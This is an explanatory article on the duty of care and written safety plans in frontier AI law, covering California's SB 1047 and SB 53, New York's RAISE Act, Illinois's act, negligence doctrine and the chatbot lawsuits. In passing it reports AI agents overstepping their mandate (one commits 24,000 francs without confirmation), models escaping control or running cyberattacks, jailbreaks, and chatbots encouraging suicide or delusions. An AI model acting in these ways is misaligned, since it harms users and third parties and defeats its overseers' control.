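# Reasonable care and written safety plans for frontier AI developers

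## The duty of care and the written safety plan

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest and most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2024, lawmakers in several American states have tried to make these companies guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a destructive cyberattack on its own. The lawmakers have relied on two legal duties. One is to take reasonable care, meaning the caution a sensible company would use in the same circumstances, weighing the risk against the burden of reducing it. The other is to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it.

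The duty of care is much older than the written safety plan. It leaves a company free to decide how to behave, and a court examines that behaviour later, usually because someone has suffered harm and sued. A company is negligent, and must pay for the damage, if it failed to take reasonable care and so harmed someone to whom it owed that care. Because the standard is general, it covers dangers that no legislator thought of, but it also makes it hard for a company to know in advance what a court will require. A lawsuit is also a poor remedy for harm as severe as a mass poisoning.

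A plan requirement takes effect before anyone is hurt. The company must write down how it will look for dangers and what it will do about them, and a regulator can then compare its conduct with the plan. The obvious weakness is that the company writes the plan, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents California's current law as this kind of approach, relying on disclosure instead of official approval before release or "ex post liability alone" (liability after the fact).

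### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California first tried to use both tools together. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to keep a written plan for doing so. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate did so the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to the legislative tracker in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

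*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) recalls that critics mainly objected to new liability for AI harms, a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and identity checks on cloud computing customers. Newsom's statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about what the systems can do and how fast they are changing. He commissioned a working group to supply that evidence. Its California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) stressed whistleblower protection and alignment with the industry's leading safety practices. Singer was a lead writer of that report, which is relevant to his praise for the law that followed.

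That law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also by Wiener. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 kept the written plan but dropped the statutory duty of reasonable care.

New York made a similar change within a year. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which then regulated conduct as well as documents. It barred developers from releasing a model that they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's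 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The resulting amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the December text and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and omits the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

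Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it does not require companies to have a safety plan until January 1, 2028, when a duty to hire an independent auditor also begins.

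California and New York each dropped a rule about conduct before their laws were final but kept the rule about documents. As of October 2026, only California's plan requirement is in force.

### Who must write a plan, and against what harm

All four measures start with the amount of computing used to build a model, add a financial test, and define the harm that the plan must address. The table gives New York's law as amended.

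| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Computing used in training | Money test | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | "Critical harm": mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, at least $500 million in damage |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
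| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 1, 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 1, 2027; plans from 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Latham & Watkins calls the thresholds in the three enacted laws "materially identical" and expects that almost any developer covered by one law will be covered by the others if it operates in those states.

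An "operation" here is a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication. To find the total, a developer under the enacted laws adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training on an existing model. SB 1047 separately defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs fall short of full capacity, so they would take longer. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that a few models had passed the 10^26 threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and they expected other major developers to follow soon. Brookings places every existing model several orders of magnitude below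 the threshold, which cannot be right if those estimates are even roughly correct.

SB 1047's financial threshold was based on the cost of training a model, whereas SB 53's is based on the revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. SB 1047 would have fully covered a start-up with no sales that spent $150 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, the same start-up is a frontier developer but not a "large" one. It must publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it need not write a safety plan. New York's June 2025 text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendment replaced that spending test with one based on revenue.

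Any computing threshold will miss some dangerous models. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below the threshold in 2025, although tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training could also allow more capable models to fall below the threshold. The California Legislature anticipated some of this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the department cannot change them itself.

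The harm threshold requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must also come about because the model (1) gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or to what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage, however large. Harm from information that the public could already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count toward the threshold.

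SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in some respects. If a criminal group used a model's precise instructions to shut down a power grid, SB 1047 counted that as critical harm when the damage was great enough. The wording of SB 53 seems to exclude this case, because people directed every step and the model never escaped anyone's control. SB 53 is wider in other respects. It covers a model's unsupervised cyberattack on any target, whereas the cyberattack clause of SB 1047 covered only critical infrastructure. It also specifies a number of casualties, whereas SB 1047 referred only to "mass" casualties.

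SB 1047 called the written plan a "safety and security protocol". The three enacted laws call it a "frontier AI framework" and define it as documented technical and organisational protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large frontier developer must write this document, implement it, comply with it and post it on its website.

### The duty that already applies

AI companies in California had a duty of care before SB 1047, and they still have one after Newsom's veto. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code makes people answerable for injuries they cause to others by "want of ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person". "Ordinary care" means the same as reasonable care, and in law a company is a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis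 of an early draft of SB 1047, lists the section under existing law.

Section 1714 has no computing threshold, revenue test or minimum number of victims, so it applies even to a two-person start-up and to an injury to one person. If a developer skipped a test that would have shown its model giving usable advice on making a nerve agent, and a customer followed the advice and poisoned a dozen people, the survivors could bring an ordinary negligence claim. They would not need a special AI law to sue, even though a dozen victims is too few for SB 53's threshold. They might lose, because the developer would argue that the poisoner caused the harm. Section 1714 also reduces what claimants can recover to the extent that their own carelessness contributed to the injury.

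None of the frontier AI laws removes the duty of care under negligence law. A clause in California's SB 53 makes its duties additional to those that other laws impose, and preserves the rights and remedies people already have. SB 1047 had the same clause, and legislators in New York and Illinois copied it. A breach of the New York or Illinois act gives private citizens no right to sue, and only California's Attorney General can seek the penalties under SB 53. An injured person must therefore rely on the general law of negligence, and can use a company's safety plan at most as evidence.

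In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declares that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's act repeats the sentence. But findings give a legislature's reasons for acting and impose no obligations. The sections of SB 53 that carry penalties concern missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow one's own plan. Brookings therefore overstates when it says the catastrophic-risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". A company that wrote a weak plan, published it and followed it could comply with SB 53 and still be careless under section 1714.

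### What Congress could override

Congress can displace, or pre-empt, state law, and each of these state laws allows for federal action. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules, but not their safety-plan rules, by following an equivalent federal rule. The Illinois provision is broader and allows compliance with a designated federal regime to substitute for compliance with the Illinois act, provided that the regime also requires independent audits.

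The Trump administration is campaigning for comprehensive federal legislation to replace the patchwork of state laws, and the Mondaq summary notes that New York's law is in tension with that campaign. Brookings describes an executive order meant to penalise states that regulate AI and leaves open whether it will deter them, but the order did not deter Illinois.

When Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an outline for federal AI regulation on October 7, 2026, Congress had still not decided whether federal rules would replace state ones. She proposed federal safety standards and independent audits, and her introduction said that developers should not release covered models until an audit had confirmed that they met the standards. The outline is not a bill, and it does not address whether federal rules would replace state ones. The Cato Institute,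 a libertarian think tank, considers that omission one of the outline's main faults. Cato argues that if federal law sets only a minimum, states can keep adding requirements, and the strictest state's rules become the national standard in practice. Supporters of the state laws could reply that a weak federal statute with full pre-emption would protect the public less than California law already does.

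The effect of federal pre-emption would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for frontier AI, the three plan requirements would no longer apply, but section 1714, which does not mention AI, would probably remain. A statute that barred all state-law claims over harm from AI models would also remove the general duty of care.

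## How a court decides whether care was reasonable

Anyone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove four things: that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused their injury, and that the injury is one the law compensates. Take again the developer that skipped a test, and whose model then helped a customer to make a nerve agent. The survivors of the poisoning have medical bills and lasting injuries, so damage is easy to prove. Duty should not be hard either. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, likewise conclude that the ordinary duty of care covers AI developers by default. (Tort law is the law of civil wrongs, and negligence is its most general branch.)

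The duty of care is much narrower when a victim loses only money or suffers only distress. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations. He argues that neither victim could recover under current negligence law, however careless the developer was. He wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover conduct by AI agents that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Few catastrophes would fall into this gap, because most would kill people or destroy property, but a cyberattack that only stopped businesses from trading might.

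Breach and causation are harder to prove, and most of the legal argument about frontier AI concerns them.

### Hand's formula

The best-known account of breach comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it was moored at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied outside it. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and all six barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's owner sued, and the court had to decide whether the owner's own carelessness should reduce the compensation.

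Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*., wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Hand applied the formula without putting figures into it. He reasoned that because the harbour was crowded and wartime crews were constantly moving barges during the short January days, it was fair to expect a man on board during working hours. He declined to decide whether anyone had to be there at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He also noted that the risk varied with the circumstances and grew when a storm threatened. By the same reasoning, a check that a developer could be excused for skipping on a weak model might be required for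 a much stronger one.

Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now teach under his name. The modern version compares the cost of an additional precaution with the resulting reduction in expected harm. It is more useful for AI because no safety test removes all the risk.

Here is an invented example. A developer could spend $20 million on extra testing before it releases a model. If the model causes a catastrophe, the loss will be $10 billion. Suppose first that the testing would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points:

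0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

The testing costs twice what it saves in expectation, so a developer that skips it has taken reasonable care. Now suppose that the testing would lower the probability by 0.5 percentage points:

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million.

The same developer is now negligent for skipping the same test. The break-even point is 0.2 percentage points, and a jury would have to decide whether the true figure was above or below it.

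Nobody can yet measure that number. An insurer can estimate how often barges break loose because many have, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A test can show that a model gives accurate advice on nerve agents, but not how many customers would want the advice or how many of those would manage to use it. One expert witness could honestly testify to 0.1 percentage points and another to 0.5, and the verdict would depend on which of them the jury believed.

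The loss and the burden are uncertain as well. If the loss were $50 billion, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points would be enough to make the testing compulsory. The burden may also include more than the price of the tests. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law, unlike stricter rules, can take account of the public benefits of a risky activity. If testing delayed the release and users lost $40 million in benefits as a result, B would rise to $60 million, and even the reduction of 0.5 percentage points would no longer justify the testing.

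The formula gives a firm answer only when its two sides are far apart. A check that costs $100,000 is worth making against a $10 billion loss if it lowers the probability by just one in 100,000, and a developer that skipped it would struggle to defend itself. In closer cases the jury applies a broad standard to an unfamiliar technology, and Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey think this makes liability hard to predict. They add that the cost of a trial gives a developer strong reasons to settle before a verdict.

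The injured person also has to find out what the developer did, and the records are inside the company. Ramakrishnan suggests easing this burden in the clearest cases. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone, without expert evidence about how the company trained the model. He accepts that such a plaintiff would probably find enough evidence anyway, but the expense lowers settlements and may deter people from suing. His proposal would help less in the nerve-agent case if the customer had disguised his questions as ordinary chemistry, because a model that answers such questions has not obviously malfunctioned.

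### What other developers do

When a jury cannot measure the risk, it can compare the company with its competitors. If most or many companies in an industry take a precaution, courts typically treat that as strong evidence that leaving it out is negligent, according to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey. If most companies leave a precaution out, that is weaker evidence that doing so is reasonable. In 1932, a US federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, even though doing so was not yet customary in the industry.

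In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) had to decide whether two tugs were fit for a voyage without working radio receivers, although most tugs on that coast had none of their own. In March 1928 the tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed a safe harbour in fair weather, then met a gale further north, and each lost a barge. If the tugs had had working receivers, the crews would have heard the storm warnings in time to take shelter.

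In *The T.J. Hooper* (Second Circuit, 1932), Hand decided that they were not. He observed that a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. He conceded that common practice usually amounts to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He concluded that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission", and courts were still quoting that conclusion about seventy years later.

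In the tugboat case, one towing line had fitted radios to its tugs, and the others relied on their crews' own sets, if they relied on radio at all. Lawyers often remember the case as one in which the entire industry was at fault. Because practice in the industry actually varied, the judgment suits frontier AI fairly well, where the few developers also follow different practices. Suppose there are five developers, and two pay outside experts to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons. A plaintiff suing one of the other three would compare those two to the towing line that had radios. The defendant would reply that most developers don't commission such tests, which would no longer be true if a third developer started doing so.

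Careful developers can thus raise the standard for everyone else, which is why Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey encourage them to publicise their methods. Presumably, a leading company that abandons a precaution also gives its rivals a better excuse for not having it. AI safeguards also differ from radios in a way that favours developers. Everybody in 1928 knew what a radio did, but a developer can often say truthfully that nobody has shown how much a given safeguard reduces the risk.

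Courts can also compare a developer's conduct with published standards. Voluntary AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, suggests that developers make a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that a court could treat this as reasonable practice under *The T. J. Hooper*, whatever the industry does. They also argue that many AI companies "are already breaching at least one duty of care" because they seem to have no such plan.

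The first part of this argument is sound, but the second is overstated. A voluntary standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may reject it. The claim about missing plans relies on a 2024 source, and a company's practices may have changed since. Even a company with no plan to halt is liable only if the lack of one causes an injury.

### What a careful developer would do

Several scholars have tried to say what reasonable care would involve in practice. Taken together, the lists in the RAND study and in *Catastrophic Liability* would have a developer:

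- test each model for dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would;
- train the model to avoid unsafe behaviour and add safeguards that are reasonably hard to get around;
- protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's controls;
- monitor how customers use the model and step in when the use is dangerous;
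- record what the model turns out to be able to do, including surprises during training, and what the company decided to do about it;
- keep a plan for halting development or deployment, and a safety board with the authority to carry it out.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes further duties for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A reasonable agent would check each step against the user's limits, state its uncertainty, confirm with the user before departing from the plan, and keep a log that a court could read. One of Yao's cases shows why confirmation matters. A man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

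These lists are useful for identifying kinds of precaution, but they do not establish how much testing or security is enough. To decide that, a court would have to go back to weighing cost against risk or rely on a statute. SB 1047 would have listed factors for making that decision.

### Causation and new kinds of harm

A plaintiff must prove both that a developer was careless and that the carelessness contributed to the harm. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand considered causation separately for the hole in the barge's hull and for its sinking. The attendant's absence had not caused the barge to break loose, since the tug's men would have ignored his protests had he been there, so the owner recovered in full for the hole. But an attendant on board would have called for pumps, so his absence contributed to the sinking, and the owner had to bear a third of that loss.

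In the nerve-agent case, the survivors would have to show that the missing test would have exposed the dangerous advice, that the company would then have blocked it, and that the poisoner would not have got the same help from a textbook or another company's model. The last point may be the hardest to prove, though it gets easier as models' advice becomes more useful than anything already in print.

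Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that when an AI agent chooses its own methods, it is hard to see which human decisions led to the harm. A user who gave a lawful instruction did not choose the harmful step, and the developer may not have predicted it. They propose that courts examine the system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its makers took. California's Assembly Bill 316, as Yao explains, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. Claimants still have to prove carelessness and causation.

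A developer is also not liable in negligence for harm that it could not reasonably have foreseen, and some of the feared catastrophes have no precedent. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey see arguments on both sides. Experts have publicly discussed the risks of misuse for years, and leading developers take precautions against them, which suggests that the risks are foreseeable. But many of them have never materialised, which suggests that they are not. One reply is to judge foreseeability at a general level. A developer may be unable to predict which instruction its model will misread, but it knows that models sometimes behave in ways that nobody intended. Yao accepts that this establishes a duty to take some care, but doubts that it helps a court divide the blame among a developer, a user and a company in between that adapted the model.

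The general approach seems right for the dangers that developers test for. A company that screens its models for help with nerve agents cannot easily claim that it never imagined a poisoning. It would have a much better defence if the harm was one that no one had described.

### Crimes and jailbreaks by users

In most catastrophes that involve a weapon, a criminal will have used the developer's model to harm the victims. The developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm, and will argue it more forcefully if the criminal had to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards).

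In most American courts, a person who makes a crime possible can still be liable for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey write that a defendant who carelessly enables someone else to do harm is usually liable if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts require that the harm was especially foreseeable, and in some cases courts refuse liability altogether. States already disagree about when people who enable the misuse of guns should be liable, and the three scholars would not be surprised if states disagreed about AI as well. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. This comparison is an argument about what AI law should be, and a court hearing an AI case would not have to follow it.

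A jailbreak does not change the analysis much. If the company knew that people were using a certain kind of trick to circumvent its safeguards, its next use was foreseeable, and a court would ask whether the company did enough to stop it. If the company had done thorough red-teaming and the attacker then invented a new kind of trick, the company probably took reasonable care.

A plaintiff can more easily show that a crime was foreseeable if the company had a warning about the particular user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints allegations from the complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, in which a woman is suing over her former boyfriend's conduct. She says that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for activity concerning "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated his account, and that an employee restored it the next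 day. She later reported him as her stalker. According to the complaint, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing, and he went on to make death threats against her. These allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the company will find it hard to argue that his behaviour was unforeseeable.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes AI agents that hire people through online job platforms to do parts of a crime, without any of them knowing the whole. If the user had asked only for something lawful, no human in the chain would have intended the crime. Krook proposes changes to criminal law, including offences for developers that would not require proof of intent. In a negligence case on the same facts, the developer would lose its best argument about causation, which is that a criminal was to blame.

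### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They then cannot monitor how people use the model, fix a fault in every copy or recall it, and a user can remove the safeguards by training it further. The developer can argue that whoever removed the safeguards is responsible for the result. The counterargument is that removal is foreseeable, so the developer has to take it into account before publishing. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey accordingly count it as careful practice to release a model in a way that minimises the chance of others removing its safeguards.

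In terms of Hand's formula, open release raises P, because precautions such as monitoring no longer work. It also raises B, because keeping the weights private deprives the public of benefits, which Kierans and colleagues say include wider access to AI and making safety research possible. These benefits should easily justify publishing a model that could not help anyone kill many people. If a model could give such help, its developer would have to show that it had tested the model with the safeguards removed, since many users will run it that way.

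Ramakrishnan regards open release as a reason to rely on negligence. The special rules on defective products apply only to things that companies sell or distribute commercially, which excludes many open releases, as well as harm from stolen weights and from models that a company uses only internally. The general duty of care in negligence covers all three.

### Losses that no company could pay

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Return to the invented test that costs $20 million and lowers the probability of a $10 billion loss by 0.5 percentage points. The law requires it. But if the developer's total assets are $3 billion, it can never lose more than that, and the test saves it an expected

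0.005 × $3 billion = $15 million.

A developer that thinks only of its own money will skip the test, because the disaster would bankrupt it and leave most of the victims' losses unpaid. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey recognise this weakness and suggest regulation as one way to make up for it.

Insurance is a partial answer, because an insurer has its own reasons to check what the company is doing. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends combining insurance with strict liability for a subset of AI harms. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. But no insurer could cover the largest losses. Kierans and colleagues would copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of nuclear operators at the amount of insurance available. AI developers would be offered a cap in exchange for certified safety practices. Kierans and colleagues admit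 that a cap does not limit the harm itself. It also weakens a company's incentive to take care, as a shortage of assets does, so the scheme would depend on the quality of the certification.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants companies to pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current law is wrong to require proof of negligence and to greatly limit punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. He would apply strict liability to AI harms and make punitive damages easier to obtain. He reasons that a small accident sometimes reveals that a company was running a much larger risk, for which nobody could ever collect damages.

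Invented figures show how this would work. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that exceeds the developer's assets by $90 billion. The expected loss that the company will never have to pay is $90 million. Suppose also that the same defect has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident, with damages of $2 million. To make the company bear the whole risk, a court would have to award punitive damages after the minor accident of

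$90 million ÷ 0.1 = $900 million.

Such an award would get the attention of other developers, but it is 450 times the actual damage, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the damage will satisfy the Constitution. The calculation also depends on the probability of catastrophe, the same unmeasured number that made Hand's formula so hard to apply. Weil says that other scholars accept nearly all of his account of current law, but that his proposals are much more controversial. He says most critics doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals could pass.

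There is a case for strict liability even without punitive damages. In the first version of the testing example, the precaution cost $20 million and saved $10 million. A company would skip it under either rule, but if the catastrophe happened, the company would pay under strict liability, while the victims would bear the loss under negligence. Under strict liability, the company would have to estimate the value of the test instead of the court, and it knows more about its model than any jury. It would also have to consider whether to release the model at all, a decision that negligence trials seldom examine.

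Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. If a model helps thousands of firms defend their computers and one criminal attack a hospital, strict liability makes the developer liable for the attack, while most of the benefit goes to people who pay it little or nothing. The developer may then withhold useful capabilities. This objection is serious for ordinary harms, but it is weaker for a capability whose main effect would be to help somebody cause mass casualties, the kind that the frontier AI laws address.

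He also worries that liability, including liability for negligence, can discourage companies from looking for risks or disclosing them, because a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew about it. Since the public depends largely on developers to discover what their models can do, he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and urges regulation that gives government bodies or neutral experts the power to check.

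### The chatbot lawsuits

The first large group of negligence claims about these models concerns conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the companion chatbots on Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Ramakrishnan reads the ruling as early evidence that such plaintiffs can get their negligence claims before a jury. *Garcia* itself never reached one, because the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases.

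*Raine v. OpenAI* began in August 2025, over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to ChatGPT. The San Francisco Superior Court is now handling it together with eleven other cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to this, which described eight of the cases. Of those eight, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four rely partly on negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff use the breach of a statute to show carelessness. The statute in all four is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

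OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a service. If the court agrees, the rules on defective products will not apply, and ordinary negligence will matter more. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI will probably also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but this defense is unlikely to succeed. A recent social media case supports that view. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube in June 2026 for harming a minor. The judge held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred a claim about the platforms' design, as distinct from the content on them. Meta expects to win on appeal.

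On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Most of these cases concern harm to the user, so they offer little guidance on what a developer owes to strangers. The lawsuits over the killing of Suzanne Adams are an exception. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his is suing in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed both cases to continue, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He did not rule on whether OpenAI had been careless, but he did distinguish encouraging harm to third parties from encouraging self-harm.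 Adams's estate will have to persuade a court that a developer can be responsible for a killing by its customer, and the victims of a chemical attack would have to do the same.

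## What California's SB 1047 would have required

The final text of SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care before training a covered model and again before releasing one. The bill applied to critical harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", so a developer could have broken the law even when a criminal had used the model to do the harm.

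### Where the duty applied

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a written safety plan before training began. The plan had to specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to set out a testing procedure, and the developer had to take reasonable care that the tests would reveal whether the model, or a modified copy of it, posed such a risk. A catch-all clause required reasonable care in adopting any other appropriate measures.

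More duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. Internal use therefore counted. A company that wanted an unreleased model to write its own software would first have had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm;
- record its tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
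- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care to ensure that the model's actions, and any critical harm they led to, could be reliably attributed to it.

The attribution duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", and the bill named no method. A developer might have complied by keeping logs or marking the model's output. Either would have helped victims prove causation, because they cannot sue a model's maker without showing that the attacker used that model.

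The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it internally beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This clause did not mention care, so it was unclear whether a developer would have violated it by releasing a model after testing it with reasonable care but missing a dangerous ability. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanatory guide to the bill, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which does not settle the question. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, and then the prohibition would have added little to the duty of care. If the court had looked instead at how dangerous the model really was, the prohibition would have been much stricter.

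After release, the developer would have had to review its safeguards every year, hire an independent auditor (from 2026) and send the Attorney General a statement signed by a senior officer. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the plan would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August 2024, the bill used a different standard. In June, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify tests sufficient to give that assurance. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

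The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard from how confident a developer could be in the result to what the developer did. Suppose a company runs every known test on a new model and still cannot tell whether the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the June text, its plan would be inadequate because the company could not give reasonable assurance. Under the final text, the company could argue that it had done what a careful company would do. It might still lose, since a careful company might hold back a model it does not understand.

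Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said that reasonable assurance was probably a more demanding standard than reasonable care but a less established one, because reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. It expected the change to reasonable care to bring "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". That seems right, although a court would still have had difficulty measuring the risk.

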